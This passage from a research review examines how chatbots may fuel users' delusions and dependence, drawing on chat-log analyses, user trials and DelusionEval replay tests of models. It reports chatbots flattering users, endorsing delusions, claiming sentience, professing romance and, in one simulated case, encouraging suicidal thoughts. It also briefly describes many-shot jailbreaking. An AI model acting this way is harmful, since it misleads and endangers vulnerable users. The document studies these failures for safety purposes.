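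The chatbot's influence on its own later messages is much clearer. It is strong and fades slowly, and it builds up because a new delusional message often arrives before the effect of the last one has gone. For an average participant, a chatbot with no earlier delusional messages in the conversation has about a 7 per cent chance of producing one. After one such message, the chance rises to about 17 per cent. After a long unbroken run of them, it would reach about 81 per cent, even if the user had said nothing delusional.

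In the real conversations, the chatbot's influence on its own messages added an average of 1.08 to the log-odds of delusion, compared with 0.25 to 0.39 for each of the other pathways. For about a quarter of messages, it multiplied the odds of delusion by more than seven. Raised influence also remained detectable longest in this pathway, for 17 messages, compared with nine for the user's influence on their own messages, eight for the chatbot's influence on the user and five for the user's influence on the chatbot.

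A likely reason is that the chatbot's context includes its own earlier replies, and a continuation that fits them is usually more probable than one that contradicts them. The researchers compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the initial push. Sycophancy might explain why a chatbot first accepts a false idea, and consistency with its earlier replies might explain why it keeps affirming that idea. If so, chatbots would need to be able to retract earlier statements as well as be less flattering. The researchers recommend testing for this ability. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) has since used the same logs to build a test of chatbots.

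### Does the chatbot influence the user at all?

To test whether the chatbot influenced the user's delusions, the researchers removed the chatbot-to-user pathway and refitted the model, so that the chatbot responded to the user's delusions but had no effect on them. The two-way version fitted the logs significantly better than this one-way version (χ² = 3,007.66, with three degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). With more than 390,000 messages, though, even a weak influence would be statistically significant, so the size of the effect is more informative. After one delusional message from the chatbot, the odds that the user's next message was delusional were about 1.7 times higher.

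This kind of evidence is called Granger causality. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if the past of both series predicts the second's future better than the second's past alone. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it accounts for the order of events, but a hidden common cause can still produce it. For example, someone whose mania worsened over a single night might steer the whole conversation towards grander ideas, which could appear in the chatbot's long replies before they appeared in the user's own short messages. The researchers say that their estimates are not definitive evidence of cause, and that an experiment designed to create delusions would be highly unethical.

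The labelling may also have exaggerated the influence. When the language model labelled a user's message, its input included the three previous messages. If a chatbot told a user they had discovered a new force of nature and the user replied "exactly", the reply would count as delusional only because of what the chatbot had written. That label would often be right, but this method builds a link between the two messages into the data.

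The researchers also suggest how a chatbot might turn a harmless odd belief into a harmful one. They cite earlier research in which 11 per cent of healthy adults had more delusional ideas than the average patient in hospital with psychosis. The patients differed in being more preoccupied with their ideas, more convinced of them and more distressed by them. A chatbot that kept returning to an idea might increase a person's preoccupation and conviction. Those two traits are close to what fixation means, but the model records only whether a message endorses a delusion, not how firmly the person believed it or how much of the day they spent thinking about it.

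### Starting a new conversation

If a chatbot's own earlier replies keep a delusion going, starting a new conversation should help, because the chatbot would no longer have those replies in its context. Allan Brooks's experience fits this, since Gemini rejected his discovery when he described it from scratch.

The preprint does not test this, however. Its statistical model assumes that every trace resets to zero at the start of each conversation. The researchers could check that assumption with the same logs by comparing a chatbot's last replies in one conversation with its first replies in the next.

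The benefit is probably smaller in practice, because a memory feature can bring the old theme back and users can carry it over themselves. One of the 19 participants asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into many conversations, revising it along the way. The chatbot told this person that they had built a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding". Other participants devised coded messages to check that "their" chatbot was still there. Even if the chatbot starts afresh, the user still holds the same beliefs.

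### From career advice to a wedding

One participant's log contains almost the whole progression from a practical task to fixation. The participant began by asking the chatbot for career advice and later seems to have used it as the main place to work through their thoughts. The conversations turned mostly to spiritual life and romance, with repeated references to divinity and a goddess. Soon afterwards, the participant was planning a wedding with one of the characters the chatbot was playing. The researchers list romantic attachment and AI sentience among the log's themes.

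The case shows that the change of topic can happen, but not that it is typical. Of the 19 short summaries the researchers published, this is the only one that begins with an ordinary practical task. Another begins with writing a screenplay. The user became attached to a recurring character and developed romantic feelings for the chatbot after it wrote love letters. A third begins with brainstorming inventions and leads to ideas such as hair working as an antenna for consciousness. Most of the others begin with subjects such as physics, philosophy, mental health or sexual roleplay, or with a strange belief already in place.

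These summaries probably understate practical use, since they describe only each person's main transcripts. Five participants supplied just one conversation, and many logs leave out part of the person's history. The two studies do not measure the move from practical to personal topics, because none of the 28 codes identifies a practical request or records who introduced a new subject. It may be possible to measure this move from the logs of 11 participants, whose dated messages span between 346 and 1,006 days.

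In some other logs, roleplay or fiction gradually turned into what looked like real belief. One user began by discussing science fiction and came to think they were a character with supernatural powers. It can be hard to tell from a log when someone has stopped pretending, and the researchers had to revise their instructions to the language model many times to separate roleplay from sincere statements. "People are really believing the AI," Jared Moore, the first author of the original study, says in Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them*.

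### How ordinary users' topics change

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the change of topic. The researchers recruited 300 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. All had held at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT and been active for at least 90 days, but the researchers did not select them for having come to harm. Participants used their right under European data protection law to request copies of their chat histories, then donated them. The analysis covers about 135,000 conversations from January 2023 to October 2025.

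The researchers used GPT-4o to label the subject of each conversation and ChatGPT's role in each turn (an assistant following instructions, an advisor or a companion). GPT-4o's labels matched human judgement 70 per cent of the time for subjects and 72 per cent for roles.

Over time, the participants' use broadened and became more personal. The share who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from around 40 per cent in May 2024 to nearly 70 per cent by mid-2025. Companion turns grew from 5.7 to 9.1 per cent of the average participant's use, and most of them involved roleplay or mental health. The share of conversations about programming was 52 per cent lower with GPT-4o than with the older GPT-3.5, while the shares about health and mental health were 33 and 19 per cent higher. By mid-2025, most participants were disclosing personal data.

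These are the early steps of the progression, seen in people who were not selected for having been harmed. As with the heavy users Manoli and colleagues interviewed, steps this common do little to predict who will become fixated. The study did not measure delusion or compulsive use, and even in 2025 the average participant treated ChatGPT as an assistant or advisor in more than 90 per cent of their turns.

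Karnam and colleagues also looked at who steered the conversation, which matters because the theories leave open whether the user or the chatbot introduces a new subject. The share of conversations in which the user took up at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11 to almost 50 per cent. The share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like language, such as saying that it was glad or sorry, rose from about 30 to 60 per cent, while users' tendency to address it like a person stayed roughly level. Chatbots may therefore be doing more to lead conversations than before. However, the measure of steering counts any follow-up question or offer, including an offer to improve a piece of work, so it does not show that ChatGPT led people towards personal subjects.

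The study also doesn't show that trust built on practical tasks caused the change. Most of the growth came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, which made spoken conversation more natural. People treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35.2 per cent of spoken turns, compared with 13.7 per cent of other turns. The new product could have changed everyone's habits at once, however long they had used ChatGPT. Heavier use could also explain some of the broadening, since people who have more conversations in a month have more chances to raise a new subject.

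### When researchers follow people from their first day

To separate changes in users from changes in the product, researchers need to align users' histories by start date. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, did this for 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, covering up to six months of 2024. They counted anyone who had not appeared in the previous three months as a new user. They divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first with the last.

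Copilot's users as a group shifted towards more complex tasks, but mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. Individual habits barely changed, although people narrowed their use over time, with the number of different subjects and purposes falling by about 10 to 30 per cent. From the beginning, the most active users were more likely than occasional users to discuss programming and professional writing, and less likely to make small talk. Their small talk also became slightly less common over time. These findings are evidence against the idea that practical use generally grows into personal conversation.

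The result also shows why trends across a whole population are weak evidence for the progression. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* describes use broadening towards conversational, reflective and personal topics, but does not establish that the same individuals changed. Its conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people agreed to share in return for free access. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users differ greatly from an ordinary consumer chatbot's, with far more heavy users and many automated requests.

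However, Copilot may have been a poor place to look for fixation. In early 2024 many people used it like a search engine, and simple factual questions made up 62.4 per cent of tasks at the start of the study period. Six months may also be too short, since the participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* had been active for nearly two years on average. The categories were coarse and did not measure emotional disclosure or how strongly someone felt about a subject.

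Hicke and Tomlinson point out that people may change in different ways that cancel out in an average. If a few dozen of their 11,905 users had moved from spreadsheets to all-night conversations about the nature of reality, the averages would hardly have changed. To find such people, researchers would have to look for the users whose topics and hours of use changed most, and then learn what happened to them.

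## Controlled experiments with users

When people who confide in a chatbot also come to depend on it, chat logs cannot show whether the confiding caused the dependence or the reverse, because users choose what to discuss and for how long. Researchers can test this in an experiment by randomly assigning people a topic or a version of the chatbot. The trials published since 2025 each test one or two steps of the progression, such as whether personal conversation leads to dependence or whether a chatbot's agreement makes people return to it, but none follows anyone from practical use to fixation.

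### Four weeks of practical topics

The trial most relevant to practical use came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the study. They assigned each person to one of three kinds of conversation. The non-personal group received daily prompts such as planning a three-day visit to Paris or explaining inflation to a child. The personal group received prompts such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for. The open-ended group chose their own subjects. Within each group, some people typed, some spoke to a chatbot with a neutral voice, and some to one with a warm, expressive voice.

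Participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The dependence scale contains statements such as "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot". The scale for problematic use covers compulsion, including lost sleep and failed attempts to cut down. The trial did not measure delusion.

The table shows differences in final scores, in points on each scale, adjusted for earlier scores. The two topic columns show differences from the open-ended group.

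| Outcome (scale) | Non-personal topics | Personal topics | One standard deviation more daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Contact with people (0–5) | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | +0.02 | −0.06 | +0.11 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

On average, practical topics made no significant difference to dependence or problematic use. However, Fang and colleagues found that dependence rose more steeply with daily use in the non-personal group than in the open-ended group. They write in their discussion that non-personal conversations "generally led to more emotional dependence", but their figures do not support this.

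They also found a difference among people whose use was already somewhat compulsive after the first week. For problematic use, the estimated gap between the two groups depends on that early score:

non-personal minus open-ended = −0.30 + 0.27 × (score after week one)

At an early score of 1, the lowest possible, practical topics made almost no difference. At a score of 2, people assigned to practical topics finished about 0.2 points higher, but few people scored that high, since the average was 1.20. The early score was measured after a week of assigned conversations, so it is not a true baseline.

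Most of the effects of topic are less certain than the paper suggests. The statistics reported for these regressions are consistent with 4,905 rows of data, five for each participant, although each person has only one final score. Counting everyone five times makes the margins of error less than half as wide as they should be. With correct margins, neither the average effects of topic nor the steeper rise among heavy users in the non-personal group would be distinguishable from zero. The link with early compulsive use and the link between time spent and dependence would still be distinguishable from zero. A second analysis in the paper, which accounts for repeated measurements of each person, finds no significant effect of topic or voice on any of the four outcomes.

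Participants, however, chose how long to talk. Someone who was becoming dependent would naturally talk for longer, so the last column of the table does not show that longer use causes dependence. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain the slight fall in loneliness over the four weeks. The results describe only the 39 per cent of the 2,539 people enrolled who kept going and met the researchers' conditions.

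Five minutes a day of practical conversation therefore did little to make most people dependent within a month. This is weak evidence against the proposed progression, in which practical use builds trust but is not harmful in itself. The trial could not test that role well, because participants discussed Paris on instruction and many had no need of the answer. To test the link between use and trust, researchers could give people help of varying quality with their real work, then see who chose to bring up something personal. None of the trials described here did this.

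### Personal talk and the choice of confidant

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same trial, reports how participants' preference for discussing personal issues with a human or an AI changed over the month. In the personal group, preference for AI rose by 11.6 per cent and preference for humans fell by 10.3 per cent. In the open-ended group, the changes were 9.5 and 5.4 per cent. In the non-personal group, they were negligible.

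This is the clearest experimental evidence that the change of topic matters. All three groups used the same product for a similar length of time, but only those who could or had to talk about themselves became more inclined to confide in it. Shi and colleagues argue that people often "stumble" into emotional support, for instance when a request for help with a tense email turns into a complaint about a colleague. Each good experience then makes them more likely to return to the chatbot and less likely to turn to a friend.

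The trial supports the second half of that argument better than the first. Researchers chose the conversation topics for two of the groups, so those groups could not show how often people drift into personal talk by themselves. Shi and colleagues rely partly on the posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI as evidence of that drift. They call the shift in preference "a feature of ordinary exposure", but preferences barely shifted in the group whose conversations most resembled ordinary task use. The trial also measured stated preferences, not whom people actually turned to after a bad day.

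### Friendliness in measured doses

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot that behaves like a friend creates attachment. The team, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk with a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes each weekday for a month. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

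The researchers used one open model, Llama-3.1-70B, and altered its behaviour from the inside. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The team trained a second list of numbers, a steering vector, that pushes the activations towards relationship-seeking behaviour such as humour, displays of emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. They then added it in varying amounts:

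new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The chatbot was very friendly with λ at 1, behaved as usual at 0, and was cold and formal at −1. The researchers assigned each participant one of five settings throughout, and either emotional and personal topics or debates about British policy. They also gave half of the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations.

The table shows average effects, either over the month or at its end, on scales from 0 to 100. The friendly versions have λ above 0, and the cold versions have λ below 0.

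| What participants reported | Friendly versus cold chatbot | Emotional versus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot was engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Chatbot was helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
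| Intending to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |

The chatbot's friendliness mainly changed how people saw it, while the topic of conversation had more effect on whether they relied on it and confided in it. The gap in reliance between emotional and political topics widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, which fits the idea that personal talk deepens involvement. But part of the gap comes from how reliance was measured, because the questions included whether people had acted on the chatbot's advice that week, and policy debates offer little advice to act on.

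Participants also became more likely to think that AI seems conscious (11.0 points higher with a friendly chatbot) and that it really is conscious (4.9 points). The second effect did not appear after a single session. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious, so this is a small shift in an ordinary opinion rather than a delusion.

### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

In research on addiction, "liking" is the pleasure an experience gives and "wanting" is the urge to have it again. They normally rise and fall together, but in an addiction a person may want something more and more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for early signs of this pattern in chatbot users. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the chatbot, and wanting mainly by how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over.

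On average, people found the friendly chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of each week rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the friendlier ones. Most of that rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. It could reflect a growing need for the chatbot or simply the end of a pleasant routine.

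Liking and wanting moved in the same direction for most participants, rising together in 45.2 per cent and falling together in 18.1 per cent. In 23.0 per cent, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency forming. About 28 per cent would have shown that pattern by chance if the two had changed independently, so the 23 per cent figure is not by itself evidence of a harmful process. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. One additional person showed the pattern for every 23 given a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one. When the friendly chatbot was combined with emotional topics, there was one additional person for every 11.

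The only test of behaviour gave a mixed result. At the end of the month, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent did. The rate was highest for moderately friendly versions, but on average it was no higher for friendly chatbots than cold ones. People who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot were the most likely to feel worse afterwards.

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship peaked at a friendliness setting of λ = 0.5 and dropped at λ = 1, perhaps because the model's claims of emotion and lived experience began to put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimated that a typical model released in 2025 corresponds to about 0.3, so commercial products were already close to the peak. But the steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, so the trial can't separate the effect of friendliness from that of sycophancy.

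The month of conversations had almost no effect on well-being. Emotional health was the same whether people used friendly or cold chatbots (a difference of 0.00 ± 0.05 standard deviations). Chatbot memory did not affect emotional or social health either, and it had little effect on attachment, although participants easily noticed it. This is evidence against memory being an important cause of attachment, at least over four weeks of short conversations.

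### Agreement, trust and coming back

In the proposed progression from practical tasks to fixation, validation keeps the user coming back. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where most people would judge them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The agreeable chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

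After the live conversation, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot felt about 25 per cent more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one, and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13 per cent higher. Across the experiments that compared the two styles, people also trusted the agreeable chatbot's competence and integrity 6 to 9 per cent more.

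These results support the link between validation and return, but "dependence" in the paper's title is a strong word because Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would come back and did not observe whether they did. The comparison chatbot also told people they were wrong, so some of the difference may come from people avoiding criticism rather than seeking praise. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but found that people often took them as approval.

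In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) solved part of this problem by adding a second step that removed approving language from the neutral chatbot's replies. In one of their five studies, 500 people had short conversations with an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without being told which was which. When asked to choose one to continue with, 54.6 per cent picked the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance. However, a single choice after three short chats does not amount to compulsive use.

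### Whether people notice the flattery

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, many people did not notice the flattery. They often described the agreeable chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", although it was only repeating their side of the story. In one experiment, the more objective a person thought the adviser was, the more its agreement increased their belief that they were right.

Healthy people in a short conversation thus made the same mistake as the user in Chandra and colleagues' model who had no warning about sycophancy. The experiments do not test whether the belief would keep getting stronger over many more rounds, as it can in the model.

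Cheng and colleagues labelled identical replies as coming from a person or an AI. Participants trusted the replies labelled as AI less and thought the advice was worse, but those replies shifted their judgement just as much. A more human-like style did not change that shift either.

People seem to notice more about a chatbot when they can compare it with others. In the study where participants tried three, those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Those who chose the agreeable one mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Some may have recognised the difference and preferred the comfort.

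### Effects on human relationships

Friends and relatives are often the ones who might interrupt a spiral, and several people who became fixated had withdrawn from them. Ibrahim and colleagues examined whether agreeable replies make other people seem less worth talking to. In one study, 592 people discussed a personal situation with an agreeable or a neutral chatbot, then imagined raising it with someone close to them. Those who had used the agreeable chatbot expected to need more effort to be understood (d = 0.18, where d is the difference measured in standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26).

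In the longest of the studies, researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. The prompts were about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where agreement could do harm.

| Outcome, agreeable versus neutral chatbot | Effect |
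|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as a source of advice | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19) |
| Satisfaction with real-life social contact | 5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7 (d = 0.20) |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference (d = −0.03) |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference (d = −0.08) |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference (d = 0.01) |
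| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference (d = 0.06) |

People were a little less satisfied with their social lives but did not withdraw from them. Three weeks of agreement from a chatbot did not make people think they were better than average, though they showed a slight, non-significant tendency to rate themselves above the people they knew. This last result in the table is relevant to delusion because grand ideas about oneself are common in the reported cases.

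Participants felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, even though it kept no memory of their conversations, but their certainty and mood did not rise. The feedback loop that the theories propose should have made them more certain. However, they discussed a variety of everyday dilemmas, whereas people in a delusional spiral return to one theme for hours.

Social withdrawal may take longer to appear. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and reports that sustained companionship with the chatbot predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. The study did not randomly assign participants, so some could have kept using the app because their social lives were already shrinking. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants returned for the second survey.

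### Where the experiments disagree

The trials produced three different results on personal conversation. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people assigned to personal topics ended with slightly lower dependence scores than the open-ended group, or with no reliable difference once the margins of error are corrected. Yet they became more willing to confide in an AI. In the British trial, emotional topics increased reliance. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different outcomes. The dependence scale includes an item about feeling an "unbearable emptiness" when the chatbot is distant, which people who used it for barely five minutes a day rarely feel. Reliance and willingness to confide are much milder, and a month may be enough to change them. The comparison groups also differed, since the open-ended group in the MIT and OpenAI trial could discuss personal matters, while the political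 group in the British trial debated policy.

The trials also had different results for human-like design. Friendly behaviour increased attachment in the British trial. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people given the expressive voice talked for longest (6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text) but scored 0.11 points lower on dependence after adjustment for time spent. The voice effect was not significant in the analysis that allowed for repeated measurements. Even so, the expressive voice increased time spent without a matching increase in dependence, so a longer conversation is not by itself a sign of harm.

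Chatbots are not necessarily more habit-forming than other pastimes. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. People who sign up for a trial may have little wish for a companion, so the result is weaker evidence about people who seek one out.

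### Why no trial can produce a delusional spiral

Researchers who wanted to create a delusional spiral would have to give people a chatbot they expected to make some of them seriously ill. The participants would gain nothing from it, and nobody could promise to reverse the damage. Consent would not solve the problem, because a person losing touch with reality may be unable to decide to withdraw, and a full warning about the chatbot's flattery could change how participants respond to it.

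The safeguards in a responsible trial can stop it from reaching the conditions researchers most want to understand. Kirk and colleagues debriefed participants weekly and put a button for reporting harm in every conversation. Participants used the button only to report technical problems. Fang and colleagues watched for extreme use and saw none. Their heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, while Brooks averaged more than 14 hours.

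Even without safeguards, these trials would be too small to detect a rare outcome. If none of 981 people developed a delusion in a month, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Moore and colleagues avoid exposing anyone new by replaying real users' conversations to chatbots. This method can show how a chatbot would reply but not how a person would react.

### From small effects to severe cases

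A small average effect can still make severe cases much more common. Suppose that the tendency towards fixation follows a bell curve and that only people at least three standard deviations above the average come to harm, or about 1.3 in 1,000. If agreeable chatbots moved everyone up by 0.2 standard deviations, roughly the size of the effects Ibrahim and colleagues found, the rate of harm would almost double to about 2.6 in 1,000, even though hardly anyone would notice a change in themselves.

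That calculation assumes that severe cases are extreme forms of something everyone has to some degree, which may be wrong. The assumption is most plausible for attachment and reliance, which the trials measured directly and which vary gradually between people. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their effects were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI, which fits a small shift across the whole population. The assumption is much weaker for delusion, because many of the clinical cases involved mania, drugs or lost sleep, and a person in that state may respond to agreement in a way that no healthy volunteer would. Attachment also dropped at the highest level of friendliness, so a trend may not continue beyond the range that researchers have tested.

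An ethical trial could try to reduce harm. Researchers could recruit people who already use a chatbot for hours a day and assign some of them to a less agreeable version or to regular breaks. If those people became less preoccupied than the rest, that would be direct evidence that a chatbot's agreement or long sessions help keep a fixation going, though not that they started it.

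## Tests of chatbots in long conversations

It would be unethical to lead volunteers into a delusional spiral, so researchers put chatbots through conversations of this kind and study their replies. Several teams have done this with real transcripts, staged conversations, or another language model playing the user. Most of these tests concern delusion, and a few also cover attachment. None can measure compulsive use, because they don't observe a person who might be unable to stop using the chatbot.

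### Why replies change as a conversation grows

The model behind a chatbot stays the same during a conversation, but the context it works from keeps growing. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first version of ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words of context, so the start of a conversation soon dropped out. Some recent models can take in more than a million tokens. Models also adapt to patterns in their context, which is how a chatbot picks up a user's tone without being told to.

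The same adaptation can weaken safety training. In an attack called many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills the context with examples of forbidden answers, and the more examples there are, the more likely the model is to give a forbidden answer itself. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen without the user intending it, because hundreds of replies that affirm a false idea also fill the context with examples.

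*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a model's opinions can move by asking it a question, giving it something to discuss or read, and then asking again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9 per cent. Reading usually had a smaller effect, although xAI's Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its political answers after reading texts from the opposing side. In longer exchanges, the models' stated opinions changed early, while their choices of action kept changing as the conversation went on. The researchers picked debate questions on which models often disagree, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for settled facts.

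The subject of a conversation matters as well as its length. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for signs that a model was slipping out of the helpful-assistant character that developers train it to play. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, had three open models answer the same questions as themselves and in up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They recorded the models' activations and calculated a difference:

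Assistant axis = average activations as the default assistant − average activations in other roles

A reply's position on this axis indicates how close the model is to its usual character. The roles of reviewer and consultant lie near the assistant's end, and those of ghost and bard lie near the other. When the researchers pushed a model far from the assistant's end, it often began to write in a mystical, theatrical style.

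The models stayed in character during coding, how-to questions and other bounded tasks. They drifted when users made emotional disclosures or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. Users who move from practical tasks to fixation turn to similar personal and philosophical subjects, so the change of topic may alter the chatbot's behaviour as well as the user's. Someone who learned to trust the chatbot with spreadsheets would then be relying on it in conversations where its training is least likely to keep it in character.

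In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, the open model Llama 3.3 drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. The researchers reduced such replies by limiting the model's activations to a normal range along the axis. They did not test the commercial models involved in most of the reported cases.

### Replaying real conversations

Moore and colleagues released DelusionEval in August 2026. It tests models on the harmed users' chat logs, which the team had already analysed. The researchers took 589 passages of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 people. They chose passages in which the original chatbot clearly showed at least one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. Two of the behaviours, discouraging self-harm and discouraging violence, are desirable.

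The test has three steps, repeated for each of the user's messages.

1. The model under test receives the real conversation up to that message and writes the next reply.
2. Another model, GPT-5.1, scores the reply for the behaviour in question, with the same scale and cut-offs as in the earlier analysis of the logs.
3. The researchers set the new reply aside, put back what the original chatbot wrote, and move on to the user's next message.

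The researchers tested 16 models, and the table compares six of them with the original transcripts. A model's result is the percentage of its replies that show the behaviour. In an earlier check, GPT-5.1's ratings matched those of the majority of human raters on 79.8 per cent of messages, so small differences between models mean little.

| Source of the replies | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
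|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 10.7% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |

Every model did better than the original transcripts on delusion, sycophancy, relationships and facilitating harm, but much of that improvement comes from how the researchers chose the passages. They picked moments when the original chatbot had behaved badly, so almost any new reply would look better. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet when the researchers tested it again, it endorsed delusions less than half as often. That repeat test is therefore a fairer baseline for newer models. Compared with it, GPT-5.4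 did much better on delusion, Gemini 3.1 Pro did about the same, and Grok 4.20 did worse.

Chatbots improved less on attachment than on delusion. GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion, but it expressed romantic interest in about a fifth of its replies. The romantic passages come from only six people, and some include roleplay, where an affectionate reply is not necessarily harmful.

A model can also avoid harmful replies without giving helpful ones. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba, rarely endorsed delusions or expressed romantic interest, but it discouraged self-harm in only 5.7 per cent of its replies.

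Some older or smaller models did better than newer or larger ones. GPT-4 Turbo showed delusional behaviours less often than the newer GPT-4o (32.3 compared with 50.3 per cent). Claude Haiku 4.5 showed relationship behaviours, such as expressing affection, half as often as the larger Claude Opus 4.7.

Letting a model reason before replying made little difference. In one case, a user wanted to travel the world telling people how the chatbot came to exist. A larger Qwen model wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but it treated the conversation as fiction and told her that this was the mission it was born for.

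### The effect of 350 more messages

Moore and colleagues tested the effect of conversation length by giving GPT-5.4 more of the earlier conversation. In passages about self-harm, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent when the model also received the 350 messages before the passage.

The 41.1 per cent score covers every reply in a passage, including replies to messages about something else, so it does not mean that the model ignored that share of suicidal messages. The self-harm passages come from six people. The longer test could use only conversations with 350 earlier messages available, so the two percentages are based on partly different conversations.

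A separate analysis, which adjusted for how often the chatbot had already shown the same kind of behaviour, supports a more general effect of conversation length. Each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviours by about 4 percentage points and relationship behaviours by about 6, and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy or on facilitating harm.

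One real user's message in the data reads only "Of course." Gemini 3.1 Pro answered with a map of a cosmic system called the "Great Weave", which it said had existed "before the forgetting". A safety check would need the earlier conversation, not just the latest message, to detect the danger.

Replay cannot show whether a newer model would have reached the same point, because it gives each model a conversation that another chatbot has already led astray. If the user had talked to GPT-5.4 from the start, it might have questioned the idea on the first evening. The user might then have dropped the idea, argued, or switched to another chatbot, and the later messages would have been different. After each tested reply, the conversation goes back to the original chatbot's replies, so replay also cannot show whether one sound reply would have helped, or whether the model would have held its position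 when the user objected.

### The chat product and the programming interface

Replay also leaves out the hidden instructions and memory that companies add to their products, so Moore and colleagues think it may underestimate the problem in some real chatbots. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared a product directly with the model behind it. Researchers usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send it messages, whereas most people use an app or website.

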